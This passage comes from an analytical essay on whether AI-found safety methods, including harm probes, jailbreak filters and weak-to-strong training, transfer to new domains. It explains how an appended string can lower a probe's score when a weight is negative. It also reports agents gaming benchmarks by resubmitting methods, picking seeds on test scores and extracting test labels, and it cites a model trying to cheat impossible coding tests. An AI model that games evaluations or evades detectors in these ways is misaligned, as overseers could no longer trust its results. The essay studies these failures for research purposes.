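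The pooling account also predicts that the new designs should have no advantage in domains where test prompts are no longer than training prompts. On public datasets of this kind, with a different language model, the attention probe and both AlphaEvolve designs had a median AUC of about 0.983.

Neither description of the search score includes jailbreaks. The jailbreak test takes the harmful requests from the short-attack test and applies known tricks to them, such as adding a string of characters at the end. The last column below follows from the designs and is not a result from the study.

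| Probe | Short attacks missed | Jailbreak versions missed | Can text added at the end lower the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.69% | 70.48% | Yes |
| Attention | 9.98% | 2.40% | Yes |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 5.17% | No |
| Rolling attention | 8.58% | 2.41% | No |
| AlphaEvolve, early | 9.28% | 42.28% | Yes, if a weight is negative |
| AlphaEvolve, final | 9.74% | 11.28% | Yes, if a weight is negative |

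The early AlphaEvolve probe was as good as its starting point on plain attacks but far worse on jailbreaks. Its learned weights might explain the difference. Its use of maxima doesn't, because MultiMax also uses them and missed few jailbreaks. In a model that processes text from left to right, text added at the end cannot change the activations of earlier tokens, so it cannot lower any head's maximum. If the probe adds the maxima without weighting them, the total cannot fall either.

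A negative weight removes that protection. Suppose one head reaches 4 on a harmful request and has a weight of 1, while a second reaches 0 and has a weight of −1. The total is 4. If the attacker adds a string on which the second head reaches 5, the total falls to −1 and the attack gets through.

This explanation is post hoc, and Kramár and colleagues do not propose it. The attention probe contradicts any simple version of it, because added text can lower that probe's score too, yet the probe caught a larger share of the jailbreaks than of the plain attacks. But the explanation leads to a prediction that someone could record before testing it. Retraining the early probe without negative weights should sharply reduce its misses on attacks with added strings, and should help much less with attacks that reword the request.

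### A test set built from suspected heuristics

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) started from a suspected dependency and then built a domain where relying on it should fail. They studied language models that decide whether one sentence implies another, and suspected that the models assumed a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This shortcut gives the right answer when the first sentence is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the second is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer when the second is "The judge paid the actor". They also named two narrower shortcuts, which apply when the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first or a complete grammatical unit within it.

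The researchers had reason to expect this because the training data contained 2,158 examples where the word-overlap shortcut gave the right answer and only 261 where it gave the wrong one. They then generated a test set called HANS, with 10,000 sentence pairs for each shortcut. Each shortcut gives the right answer for half of its pairs. To rule out other reasons for failure, the researchers made sure that every sentence was plausible and that the training data contained the important verbs at least 50 times in each construction the test required.

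All four models did well on ordinary test data. On HANS, they were nearly always right when the shortcuts gave the right answer, but mostly scored below 10 per cent when the shortcuts gave the wrong one. If the sentences had merely been too hard for the models, their scores should have been closer to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This pattern therefore supports the prediction much better than a general drop in accuracy would have.

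In every HANS pair, the second sentence uses words from the first, so a model that answered "implies" to any short, formulaic sentence would get the same results as one that relied on the shared words. Testing similar pairs without the shared words could rule this out.

More detailed predictions were less accurate. McCoy and colleagues linked each shortcut to the kind of model most likely to use it, but all four models failed on all three shortcuts. BERT, the strongest model, did worse on unbroken stretches than on grammatical units, although the grammatical-unit shortcut is a special case of the unbroken-stretch one. Its accuracy was 39 per cent on one type of word-overlap example and 0 per cent on another. Knowing a dependency may let researchers predict that a method will fail somewhere in a domain, but not which cases it will get wrong.

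HANS is also an artificial domain, designed to make the shortcuts fail. To know whether a model will fail on legal contracts, a researcher has to find out how often contracts contain sentences like those in HANS.

### The extrapolator's circle

The invented example assumes that the researcher knows which tokens are harmful. In a real prompt, the probe is used to find them, and anyone who could reliably find them without the probe would not need it. Philosophers of science call this problem the extrapolator's circle, a term from Daniel Steel's work on applying findings from one population to another. For example, to know whether a mouse is a good model of a human disease, a scientist seems to need the facts about humans that studying the mouse was meant to provide.

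*Extrapolation of causal effects* (2019) makes this objection to several methods in econometrics, arguing that they require so much knowledge of the new population that a researcher could work out the effect from that population alone. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott suggests that many problems in research on language models are also questions about the limits of extrapolation.

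How serious the circularity is depends on what the researcher has to measure. Measuring prompt length requires no labels, and in the Gemini study it was enough to show that the harmful share must be far below any plausible threshold. Measuring zero-shot accuracy requires correct labels, but not many. With 100 labelled examples and an accuracy of 70 per cent, the standard error is under 5 points, which is enough to tell 80 per cent from 60.

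With those 100 labels, however, the researcher could also test a finished detector directly in a few seconds. That is the better choice because it doesn't rely on having found the right dependency. Prediction is more useful when each domain requires an expensive training run, or when nobody has yet collected attacks of the new kind. Khosrowi (2021) argues more generally in *What's successful extrapolation* that some extrapolation problems are much harder than others, so there may be no single answer to whether prediction is worth the effort.

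Comparative process tracing, which *Models and mechanisms* proposes for extrapolating from animals to humans, can also reduce the work. The researcher learns how the process works in the animal, then compares it with the human process only at the stages where important differences are likely. For a probe, the stages are reading the activations, scoring the tokens, combining the scores and applying the cut-off. In the Gemini study, the moving-average probe used token scores from an averaging probe and caught 98 per cent of long attacks. This suggests that scoring still works in long prompts and that the averaging causes the failure. *Extrapolation of causal effects* doubts that process tracing will help in typical economic applications. A probe's stages are much easier to inspect than an economy's, but the effects of a 30-minute training recipe run through the whole network, so it may be closer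 to the economic case.

Medicine has a similar debate about how far understanding a mechanism can replace testing. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* examines the common claim that doctors who understand a disease can judge whether a trial's results apply to patients who were too old or too ill to take part. Understanding the mechanism helps only if that understanding covers how those patients differ from the ones in the trial.

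### What has to stay the same

Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, treat the question mathematically. They call an experimental result transportable if a researcher can combine it with observations from a new population to calculate the effect there, without repeating the experiment. The researcher first draws a selection diagram, which shows what causes what and marks where the two populations may differ. From the diagram, the researcher can determine, before anyone collects data, whether the result can transfer and what to measure in each population. Bareinboim (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, gives a criterion that works for any such diagram.

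In the simplest case, the populations differ only in how common each type of case is:

success in the new domain = Σ (success on type z in the old domain × share of type z in the new domain)

Suppose a prompt-injection defence stops 90 per cent of attacks embedded in other text and 10 per cent of attacks that make up the whole message. If 80 per cent of the attacks in the development set are embedded, the defence stops 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74 per cent overall. In a new domain where only 30 per cent are embedded, it should stop 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 10 = 34 per cent. To make this prediction, the researcher only has to count attacks of each type in the new domain.

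The calculation assumes that the defence works as well on each type in the new domain as it did in the original one. If attackers in the new domain also write more convincing embedded instructions, the 90 per cent figure no longer applies, and the researcher might learn this only by running the defence on those attacks. The researcher has to state the assumption to draw the diagram, but the diagram cannot establish that it is true. So if a prediction is wrong, the method may not have the supposed dependency, or the domains may differ in some other way that matters.

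### Who should record the prediction

The easiest way to get predictions about a method is to ask the agent that found it. The predictions could go in the short papers that Chen and colleagues freeze before training, although the agents don't yet have to include expected failures. The study's shared literature survey comes closer to what the procedure needs. Each entry should explain when a method would and would not help, so the agents already state such conditions for other people's methods.

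Freezing a paper makes it possible to check even its passing claims. The paper for the winning deception method describes a fix that generalises "without a capability tax". The trained model's score on the instruction-following test then fell by between 9.5 and 12 points. The drop was within the margin of error, so it doesn't refute the claim, and the paper had not stated how large a drop would. These papers could usefully add a section that names a dependency, a way to measure it, a threshold, and at least one domain on each side of that threshold.

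One reason not to leave this section to the agent alone is that people may miss its mistakes. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that training AI on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves those they tend to miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, which reviewers don't know to look for. The argument applies to tasks that people judge badly. Counting correct predictions in eight domains is easy to check, but it is much harder to check the decisions about what a method depends on and which eight domains to try.

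An agent could, for example, state a true but unimportant dependency and choose domains that all satisfy the important one. Every prediction would come true, and a reviewer who hadn't thought of the important dependency would see nothing wrong. This could happen without the agent intending it, because if reviewers reward papers with accurate predictions, training will favour agents that choose predictions unlikely to be wrong.

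Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often reviewers miss such errors. They cite cases such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat the tests on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, but these are errors that people caught. The worry is still strong enough to justify the easy precaution of having someone else choose the test domains after the agent has committed to a dependency and a threshold. If an AI chooses them, it should preferably come from a different family of models, because Bowkis and colleagues also warn that shared weights and training data lead to shared mistakes. In the ten-failures study, Claude Opus 4.8 both ran the agents and checked their code.

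Chen and colleagues also suggest training a forecaster to predict whether a method will work before anyone runs it. They want it to save computing time, but it could also test premise 2. One copy would get a method's frozen paper and descriptions of the new domains, and a second would get the same material plus the ablation results and the measured dependencies. If the second copy's Brier score is no better, the ablations are not helping to predict where methods fail, however convincing the explanations drawn from them are.

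## Whether a predicted failure is a legitimate scope limit

According to Premise 3, a failure predicted from a method's dependencies indicates a legitimate scope limit. This inference assumes that a correct advance prediction is good evidence that the method has the dependency, and that a method with a known dependency is sound within its limits and not overfitted. Philosophers of science offer good arguments for the first assumption. The second is much weaker, because overfitted methods have dependencies too.

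### The case for advance predictions

Accommodation means fitting a hypothesis to evidence that is already known. Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly when the hypothesis predicted it than when the hypothesis was fitted to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the debate to eighteenth- and nineteenth-century critics who pointed out that people can adjust a hypothesis to fit any amount of data.

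Karl Popper wanted theories to make risky predictions, ones that people would expect to fail if they didn't have the theory. He distrusted ad hoc hypotheses, which are added to explain one awkward result and have no other testable consequences. "The method fails on code because code is different" is ad hoc in this sense, but "the method fails wherever zero-shot accuracy is below 65 per cent" has testable consequences for every other task.

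Imre Lakatos applied a similar standard to a series of revised theories. He counted a revision as progress only if it predicted something new as well as explaining the result that prompted it. Suppose a method fails on code, and a researcher attributes the failure to zero-shot accuracy. When the method later fails on chemistry, the researcher blames the length of the problems, and when it fails on law, the style of the writing. If none of these explanations predicts anything further, Lakatos would see no progress, however well each one fits the failure it explains.

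*How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts* (Mayo, 2008) gives a more exact standard. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the result fits it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit had the hypothesis been false. Suppose 60 per cent of safety methods fail in any domain as distant as the ones under test, whatever they depend on, and the domains are independent. A researcher who predicts three failures from a dependency that doesn't exist has a probability of 0.6³ = 0.22 of being right about all three. If the researcher also predicts successes in two equally distant domains, the probability of getting everything right by luck falls to 0.22 × 0.4² = 0.035.

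By the same standard, searching for an explanation after seeing the results is unreliable. Suppose the researcher sees the five results and then tries 20 candidate dependencies, each with a 3.5 per cent chance of fitting by luck. The chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.965²⁰, or about 51 per cent. An AI agent can easily generate 20 explanations and report only the best one, and a reader who doesn't know about the other 19 would think the error rate was 3.5 per cent.

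### Whether timing matters in itself

Douglas and Magnus report in *State of the field* that philosophers still disagree considerably about how much a successful prediction is worth. John Maynard Keynes thought that prediction had no special value. In his view, someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has other reasons for it, and those reasons, combined with the fit to the data, make the hypothesis credible. A guess made without such reasons is no more credible for having been made before the data were seen.

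Colin Howson gave a simple example of accommodated evidence. Someone draws 1,000 tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and 300 are black. The hypothesis that about 30 per cent of the tickets in the urn are black comes straight from the data, and the data still support it strongly.

Mayo accepts a hypothesis built from the data if the procedure that built it would rarely produce a badly wrong one, as when someone measures a table with a ruler. An ablation that varies a condition in steps is similar. A researcher who gradually degrades the zero-shot predictions and sees where the method stops helping gets the threshold from the data, but the procedure limits the error. Choosing whichever difference between chat and code sounds most convincing does not limit it.

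On John Worrall's account, data used to fix an adjustable part of a theory support the resulting version only if the theory's central idea has independent support. Suppose a researcher knows that a method worked on mathematics and failed on code, and places the zero-shot threshold between the two accuracies. Those two results can't also show that zero-shot accuracy matters, because a threshold on any other quantity that differs between the tasks would fit them equally well. If an ablation on mathematics had fixed the threshold, the failure on code would support the claim that zero-shot accuracy matters.

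Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. Explanations of failures can overfit too, with a handful of domains in place of data points. One safeguard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the basis of their approach, scores a model as follows:

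score = ln(probability of the data under the best-fitting version) − number of adjustable parameters

An explanation with three more adjustable conditions than its rival must therefore make the results about 20 (e³) times as probable to score equally well. This is a rough guide because there are only eight domains. When people can score both explanations this way, Hitchcock and Sober see no further reason to care who predicted what.

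Timing also matters less when the pattern is obvious. In a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, one person correctly predicts 99 coin flips in advance, and another sees the same 99 flips before proposing a theory of them. Both predict heads on the next flip. Most people would trust the first person more, because that person seems to have a reliable method. Marc Lange changed the example so that the flips strictly alternate between tails and heads, and the first person's advantage largely disappears. Likewise, if a probe works on every prompt under 150 tokens and fails on every longer one, an explanation based on length is convincing even if nobody thought of it beforehand.

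Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, defends accommodation (fitting a hypothesis to existing data), partly because data that came before the hypothesis are less likely to have been manipulated to fit it. An agent that has recorded a prediction has a reason to make it come true, for example by tuning the method less carefully in the domains where it predicted failure. Someone other than the agent should therefore choose the domains and run the tests.

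The most defensible view is that predicting a failure in advance is valuable as evidence of other things, such as a limited search for explanations. That is enough reason to make such predictions for AI-found methods, since readers usually can't tell how many explanations an agent considered. But an explanation found after the failure can still be useful, especially if it comes from a controlled ablation.

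### What a correct prediction cannot distinguish

Even a severe test of the prediction only checks whether the method has the dependency. If a researcher knows that a detector relies on trigger words, as Wang, Wei and colleagues' probes seemed to do in part, they can predict that it will miss harmful requests without those words and flag harmless questions that contain them. Even if both predictions come true, the detector is still overfitted, because its success came from the vocabulary of its training sets and not from recognising harm.

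The detector's simplicity does not excuse its failure. *What is overfitting* (2021) contrasts two concepts of overfitting, one of which seems to imply that simpler models should generalise better. But a list of trigger words is about as simple as a detector can be, and it generalises badly because it responds to the wrong thing.

The jailbreak filter from the beginning shows the difficulty in numbers. Suppose there are three explanations of its success:

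- **Legitimate dependency:** it recognises garbled text, which this kind of attack relies on.
- **Known artifact:** the program that built the dataset put a double space before every garbled string, and the filter recognises the double space.
- **Unknown quirk:** it relies on something that nobody has identified.

The researcher predicts that the filter will miss role-play and translated attacks but catch new strings from the same program. The researcher gives this pattern a probability of 0.7 if the explanation is the legitimate dependency or the artifact, which leaves some room for measurement error, and 0.1 if it is an unknown quirk, which could produce the pattern by chance. Before the test, the three explanations are equally likely.

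| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the predicted pattern | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate dependency | 1/3 | 0.7 | 0.233 | 0.47 |
| Known artifact | 1/3 | 0.7 | 0.233 | 0.47 |
| Unknown quirk | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.07 |

Each posterior is the corresponding product divided by the sum of the products, which is 0.5. The correct prediction makes the unknown quirk much less likely but leaves the legitimate dependency and the artifact equally likely. A more severe test of the same kind wouldn't help tell them apart. If the quirk had only a 0.01 chance of producing the pattern, they would each have a posterior just under 0.5.

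The result also depends on the starting odds. Suppose legitimate dependencies and quirks are equally common among AI-found methods, and artifacts are three times as common as either. The posteriors would then be 0.24 for the legitimate dependency, 0.72 for the artifact and 0.03 for the quirk. There is no good estimate of that ratio, but the agents in the weak-to-strong study found artifacts so readily on mathematics and code that a researcher shouldn't assume artifacts are rare.

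To separate the explanations, the researcher needs a test for which they predict different results. One such test could remove the double space and keep the garbled text. Suppose the filter would catch the modified attacks with probability 0.8 if it recognises garbled text and 0.1 under either of the other explanations. If it catches them, the probability of the legitimate dependency rises from 0.47 to about 0.88, and that of the artifact falls to 0.11. The researcher has to know about the double space to run this test, although testing garbled strings from an unrelated attack program might expose it by accident.

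No experiment of this kind would settle whether the trigger-word detector's predicted failure is a legitimate scope limit. People can agree on what the detector depends on and still disagree about whether that dependence is acceptable. Deciding this requires criteria other than predictive success.

### Criteria for a legitimate limit

Four questions seem useful:

1. Does the dependency concern the problem itself, or how someone built the dataset?
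2. Can a user check it before deploying the method?
3. Does it hold in a class of domains wider than the development set?
4. Can an attacker remove it at will?

The question of origin is easier to answer by imagining another team building a dataset for the same problem without having seen the original. Garbled text would probably turn up again, because programs that search for effective attack strings often produce unreadable ones, but the double space would not. Trigger words are less clear-cut. Any team would find some correlation between these words and harm, because harmful requests mention weapons more often than ordinary requests do. But the strength of that correlation would depend on the harmless examples. The word "kill" is a good clue to harm if those examples are cooking questions, but a poor one if they are programming questions.

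A scope limit can be easy to check and still not be legitimate. If a detector works only when all the harmful requests in a dataset are questions, anyone can check that condition, but the detector is still relying on an artifact. A limit that nobody can check is of little use, though, because users can't tell whether their case falls inside it.

A scope limit should cover a wider class of domains than the development set. Otherwise, a trivial limit such as "the method works on data like the development set" would excuse any failure. The method should succeed in at least one independently built domain that meets the limit's condition.

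The single-benchmark jailbreak searches show how a method can fall short here. Chen and colleagues ran three teams of eight agents and scored each team on a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3 per cent of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2 per cent on JailbreakBench and 79.2 per cent on StrongREJECT. But when the researchers tested each team's winning method on three held-out refusal benchmarks, the average change in score was within 0.03 of zero. To account for these results, a scope limit would have to exclude most other tests of the same failure.

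The question about attackers applies mainly to detectors and defences, and the answer depends on how much an attacker loses by removing the feature the method relies on. An attacker loses almost nothing by rewording a request to avoid trigger words. Removing the garbled string disables the attack that depended on it, but this is a small loss if a role-play works instead. The garbled-text filter could accurately be described as blocking one kind of jailbreak, but not as protecting a model against jailbreaks in general.

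Origin and breadth help show whether the method is overfitted, while checkability and resistance to attackers affect whether anyone can rely on the limit. A method that isn't overfitted can therefore still have a limit that is dangerous to trust.

### Applying the criteria to hard cases

The answers below are judgements based on the evidence so far, and several could change with one more experiment.

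| Dependency | Concerns the problem? | Checkable beforehand? | Wider than the development set? | Removable by an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests contain trigger words | Partly | With labelled examples | Not reliably | Yes, by rewording |
| The most common answer is correct | For checking answers, but not for weak supervision | With some correct answers | Probably, where there are many independent solutions | Yes, by submitting copies of a wrong answer |
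| The attack is embedded in other text | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Depends on the application |
| The untrained model's preferences are informative | Yes | With correct labels | In some domains | Possibly, by a model that hides its ability |

The weak-to-strong study uses a shortcut that assumes the most common answer is usually right. This works when the correct answer is more common than any particular mistake. If models are right 40 per cent of the time and no single wrong answer appears more than 15 per cent of the time, the most common of many answers will nearly always be correct. If they are right 30 per cent of the time and share one mistake 45 per cent of the time, collecting more answers makes that mistake more likely to be chosen.

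That is a sensible condition for a method meant to check mathematical answers. But the study aimed to train a strong model using a weak model's labels, and the shortcut doesn't use those labels, so its success is little evidence of progress on the intended problem. The same dependency can be a legitimate limit for one purpose and overfitting for another, so a researcher can't judge it without first stating what the method is for.

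**A defence works against only one attack format.** The garbled-text filter does badly on the question about attackers because anyone typing into a chatbot can choose another format. A defence that works only when attacks are embedded in other text may do better. Attackers can message a customer-service bot directly, but if an assistant's only outside input is the text of emails, they can't turn that text into a direct message from the user. The assistant's developer controls this boundary and can check it by listing every route by which outside text reaches the model.

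It is still unclear whether the single-benchmark prompt-injection method has a legitimate limit of this sort. Its gain on InjecAgent would count as success in a wider class, provided the trained model can still use tools. The format explanation was also proposed after the results were known, so it needs to be tested with the format-swapping ablation before anyone relies on it.

**A method needs a capable model.** Wen and colleagues tried to transfer EM Posterior, which uses the untrained student's preferences to correct the teacher's labels, to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. Their best configuration improved the held-out result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. This complicates the idea that needing a capable model is the easiest limit to accept because it seems to ease with time.

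Sonnet 4 is far more capable than the original student, so a general lack of capability can't explain the result. Wen and colleagues attribute it to the model's preferences, which were too weak to correct many labels when it chose between replies A and B with a single token. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew, because they did not let it reason before choosing or try other ways of scoring the replies.

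The dependency is therefore better stated as "the untrained model must express informative preferences in the format the method uses". This explanation also came after the fact, but it suggests a clear test, in which a researcher lets the model reason first, measures its preferences on a labelled sample, and uses them to predict whether the method will help. A researcher relying on "needs a capable model" would have wrongly predicted success on Sonnet 4, and would probably have made wrong predictions about later models too.

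### Fixing the scope before the search

A researcher can avoid much of this argument by stating the intended scope before any agent starts work. Chen and colleagues partly do this in the ten-failures study by requiring the held-out benchmark to share a mechanism with the development benchmarks but come from a different distribution.

Under the rule about mechanism, a poor result on instructed lying would not have counted against a deception method, because the search targeted lying under pressure.

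Under the rule about distribution, researchers can't narrow the scope to the development set. For jailbreaks, the development benchmarks included adversarial suffixes, role-play personas and reworded requests, and the held-out benchmark used an unseen family of attacks. The researchers treated all of these as one problem, so they can't excuse a failure on new jailbreaks by attributing it to a different mechanism.

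The same commitment applies to the single-benchmark prompt-injection method. Tensor Trust was one of the development benchmarks in the main search, so the study had already treated it as part of the problem. A defence that handles only embedded attacks solves at most part of that problem. Someone could still propose it for that narrower use, but they should confirm the scope on new data because the Tensor Trust results suggested it.

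Researchers could excuse failures as out of scope by choosing convenient mechanisms. They could easily argue that garbled strings exploit a model's response to unusual tokens and role-plays exploit its tendency to adopt a role, so a filter for one shouldn't be expected to catch the other. Chen and colleagues didn't do this, but their rule wouldn't prevent it, because they give no procedure for deciding whether two benchmarks share a mechanism.

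The line between in-scope and out-of-scope failures is blurry in the study's own example. One of the human researchers who submitted ideas to the study described three ways a model abandons its beliefs on the development benchmarks: denying a known fact, accepting a false premise, and asserting a falsehood on request. The third is close to lying on instruction, which the study treats as a separate mechanism. If a method failed on a benchmark of such requests, reasonable people could disagree about whether the failure was in scope.

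Using transfer to decide whether two failures share a mechanism would be circular. If they share a mechanism only when a fix for one also fixes the other, then every failure on a held-out benchmark shows that the mechanism was different, and no method can ever fail within its scope. Researchers have to base the decision on something they can measure before they have a method.

One option is to study the untrained model. The same human proposal cites an experiment on Gemma-2-2B in which researchers copied activations from an ordinary prompt into the model's run on a version with added pressure. Resistance to the pressure rose from 49 to 86 per cent, which suggests that the model still had the right answer but the pressure kept the model from giving it. A researcher could run this experiment on each candidate benchmark. If the copied activations restore honest answers on both the development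 benchmarks and a new one, that is a reason to put them all in the same scope. If the activations have no effect on instructed lying, that is some independent basis for excluding it.

Reporting results just outside the scope would also help. Instructed lying could appear in a separate column, where readers would see a poor score but it wouldn't count against the method. The study's Petri audits don't provide these results, because their instructions name the same mechanism and call for new scenarios that elicit it.

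Testing a method only within a narrow scope can miss failures it causes, as well as those it doesn't fix. Chen and colleagues note that their main searches score only one failure at a time, so a method could cause a different one without affecting its score. They mention earlier evidence that consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer with and without some added pressure, can reinforce the model's existing bad tendencies. In their searches on 32- and 72-billion-parameter models, they therefore scored ten kinds of behaviour together and rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse. This check seems a sensible addition to any scope fixed in advance, since a method shouldn't worsen other failures even if it isn't required to fix them.

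### Legitimate limits that make a method useless

A limit can meet the criteria for legitimacy and still exclude the cases that matter. Suppose the garbled-text filter blocks 95 per cent of garbled attacks, and 80 per cent of attacks are garbled when a company installs it. The filter then stops 76 per cent of all attacks. If attackers switch to role-play until only 5 per cent of attacks are garbled, the filter still blocks 95 per cent of the garbled ones but stops less than 5 per cent of all attacks.

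Weak-to-strong training has a less obvious version of this problem. EM Posterior needs the strong model's untrained preferences to be informative, and checking this requires correct labels. Researchers have those labels for chat, mathematics and code, but they may not have them for the tasks that motivate the research, which people can't judge reliably. They could therefore understand the limit perfectly and still be unable to tell whether those tasks fall within it.

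The approach as a whole also has a clear and legitimate scope limit, because agents can only optimise against failures that someone can measure. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or were too minor in weaker models to justify one. Those failures could become dangerous in more capable models, and the approach offers no direct help with them until someone builds a way to measure them.

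## What an unexplained failure shows

According to Premise 4, a failure that no known dependency explains is due to overfitting. This inference works only if known dependencies and overfitting are the only possible causes, but several ordinary problems can also make a sound method fail in a new domain.

In an invented example, researchers move 100 AI-found methods to distant domains. Twenty are overfitted, and 18 of those fail without explanation. The other 80 are sound, but 20 of them also fail without explanation because of noise, bugs or conditions that nobody identified. Of the 38 unexplained failures, 18, or 47 per cent, involve overfitted methods. If further checks find the causes of 15 of the sound methods' failures, 23 unexplained failures remain, and the overfitted share rises to 78 per cent. Researchers therefore need to check for other causes before they conclude that a method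 is overfitted.

### Four other causes

| Cause | Check | Result that points back to overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the new domain | Repeat with new random seeds and more test questions | The drop stays the same size |
| Poor implementation or tuning | Run the new code in the original setting, then retune it in the new one | The code reproduces the original score, and retuning doesn't help |
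| An inflated original score | Retrain and rescore the method in the original setting | The score stays high there but falls on fresh questions |
| An incomplete account of a sound method | Find a further condition and use it to predict another domain | No condition predicts where the method succeeds |

Noise is the easiest cause to rule out when the drop is large. On 200 questions, noise can explain a five-point drop but not a 50-point one.

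Researchers have mistaken noise for overfitting before. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) concluded that the "overfitting" that had commonly been attributed to research agents during long searches came from noisy evaluation, not memorised data. They fixed the data splits, hid the labels from the agents, and used one set of examples to guide the search and another to pick the winner. Performance then kept improving between 24 and 72 hours. Their result concerns new examples from the same competitions, so it is weak evidence about distant domains.

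Splitting a score into its components can show that a fault is narrower than the total suggests. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents wrote programs to process recordings of Quran recitation, and a lower score was better. One run by Codex scored 0.05 on the data it optimised on and 0.59 on held-out data, but 0.50 of the held-out score came from one component, which measures mistakes about when to abstain. The remaining 0.09 was within the range of three runs by Claude, from 0.08 to 0.15. Something went wrong with abstention, but the rest of the program transferred about as well as Claude's programs. The researchers had predicted before the runs that Codex would show a much larger gap than Claude, and a reader who saw only the total for this run would see severe overfitting and count it as strong support for that prediction.

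An incomplete account is the hardest cause to rule out, because there is always another condition to try. For example, single-part ablations can miss a dependency when a redundant part hides it, so a researcher who has run only those has weak grounds for calling a failure unexplained.

### Selection effects

An original score can be inflated even if the agent did nothing wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that each winning score in the ten-failures study is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner would still score about 8 points above average.

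Real methods differ in quality, so only part of the winner's lead is luck. If both quality and noise follow normal distributions, then

expected true lead = observed lead × true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 4 points and noise has a standard deviation of 3. The best of 150 methods would typically lead the average by about 13 points. The real share of that lead is 16 / (16 + 9) = 0.64, or about 8 points, and the other 5 should disappear on a retest. The drop is smaller when methods build on one another and answer the same questions, because they make similar mistakes.

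A drop of this size on a new domain needs no further explanation. Repeating the whole search doesn't remove the bias, because the score reported for each search is its maximum. Anthropic reports that multiple runs closed an average of 85 per cent of the deception headroom, compared with 82 per cent in the main run. This shows that the agents can reach such scores repeatedly, but it doesn't show what the winning methods would score on a retest.

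The same bias affects pass-or-fail checks. In the search on a 32-billion-parameter model, the check for excessive refusal rejected a method only if its whole confidence interval lay above 1.024. The winning method scored 1.047, but its interval started at exactly 1.024, so it passed. When many methods refuse slightly too often, a search for the highest safety score will tend to pick one that passed the check by luck.

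Some agents exploited noise deliberately. Of the 39 cheating attempts that Chen and colleagues confirmed, 26 involved resubmitting the same method in the hope of a better score. In its reasoning, one agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method.

Wen and colleagues describe a more damaging version. An agent trained models with many random seeds, chose the one with the best test score, and used it to train the next generation of models. Luck in the first round became part of the training signal for the second. Other agents worked out the correct labels for their five most uncertain test examples by changing one answer at a time and checking the score. Limiting submissions suppressed these tricks only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of searching.

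Bertran and colleagues' test with a fresh agent also checks for this kind of inflation. The agent sees neither the validation data nor the original code, so if it can match the original result from a short description, that result didn't depend on details of the validation examples. The test caught every result that had exploited the validation data and cleared 91 per cent of those that hadn't.

The check can also reject a legitimate method if the description is too short. One language model's training recipe still worked when its description was compressed to 16 tokens, but performance fell sharply at eight, when the description no longer included settings such as the batch size. And the check can pass a method that relies on a dataset artifact. A fresh agent could perfectly reproduce the mathematics shortcut from a very short description, "Mark the most frequent answer as correct."

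Giving agents less feedback is another option. Bertran and colleagues told some agents only whether each model beat the previous best, and those agents did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. With 5,000 validation examples and 50 submissions, theory guarantees that the score after the seventh improvement is within 4.7 points of the true score. With 200 examples, the average in the ten-failures study, the guarantee widens to 23.5 points, which is too loose to be useful.

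Selection may also explain part of an odd result in the ten-failures study. Chen and colleagues ran Petri audits on methods from different positions on two leaderboards, where a lower audit score is safer:

| Position on leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
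| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Moving from the middle to the top of the benchmark ranking brought almost no extra safety. Chen and colleagues suggest three explanations, none of which they tested: the benchmarks can't induce any more generalisation, small models with 30 minutes of training can't become much safer, or the gains continue too slowly to detect with four methods. A fourth possible explanation is that luck affected the ranking. If it did, retraining the middle and top methods with new seeds should shrink the gap between their benchmark scores. If the gap remains, running the same methods on a larger model with more training would show whether small models and short training were the obstacle.

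### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues' attempt to transfer EM Posterior to Claude Sonnet 4 is a good test of premise 4 because the method failed and several explanations remain open. They used Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The gain of 0.5 points was within the noise, and it may be slightly too high because it came from the best of several configurations.

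Accounts of the trial differ on which method it tested. Anthropic says it was the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats the claim. But the technical account identifies the method as EM Posterior and describes it as only one of the top-performing ideas. Apparently nobody tried the method that scored 0.97, so the trial doesn't show that it fails on Sonnet 4.

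To measure the preferences it uses to correct the teacher's labels, EM Posterior shows the untrained strong model each pair of replies under several prompt templates and in both orders. It records a margin each time:

margin = ln(probability of choosing A) − ln(probability of choosing B)

The method also estimates how often the teacher is wrong on examples of each kind, based on features such as the teacher's confidence and the stability of the margins. After correcting the labels, it trains the student on them and uses the student's predictions to correct them again. It does this twice.

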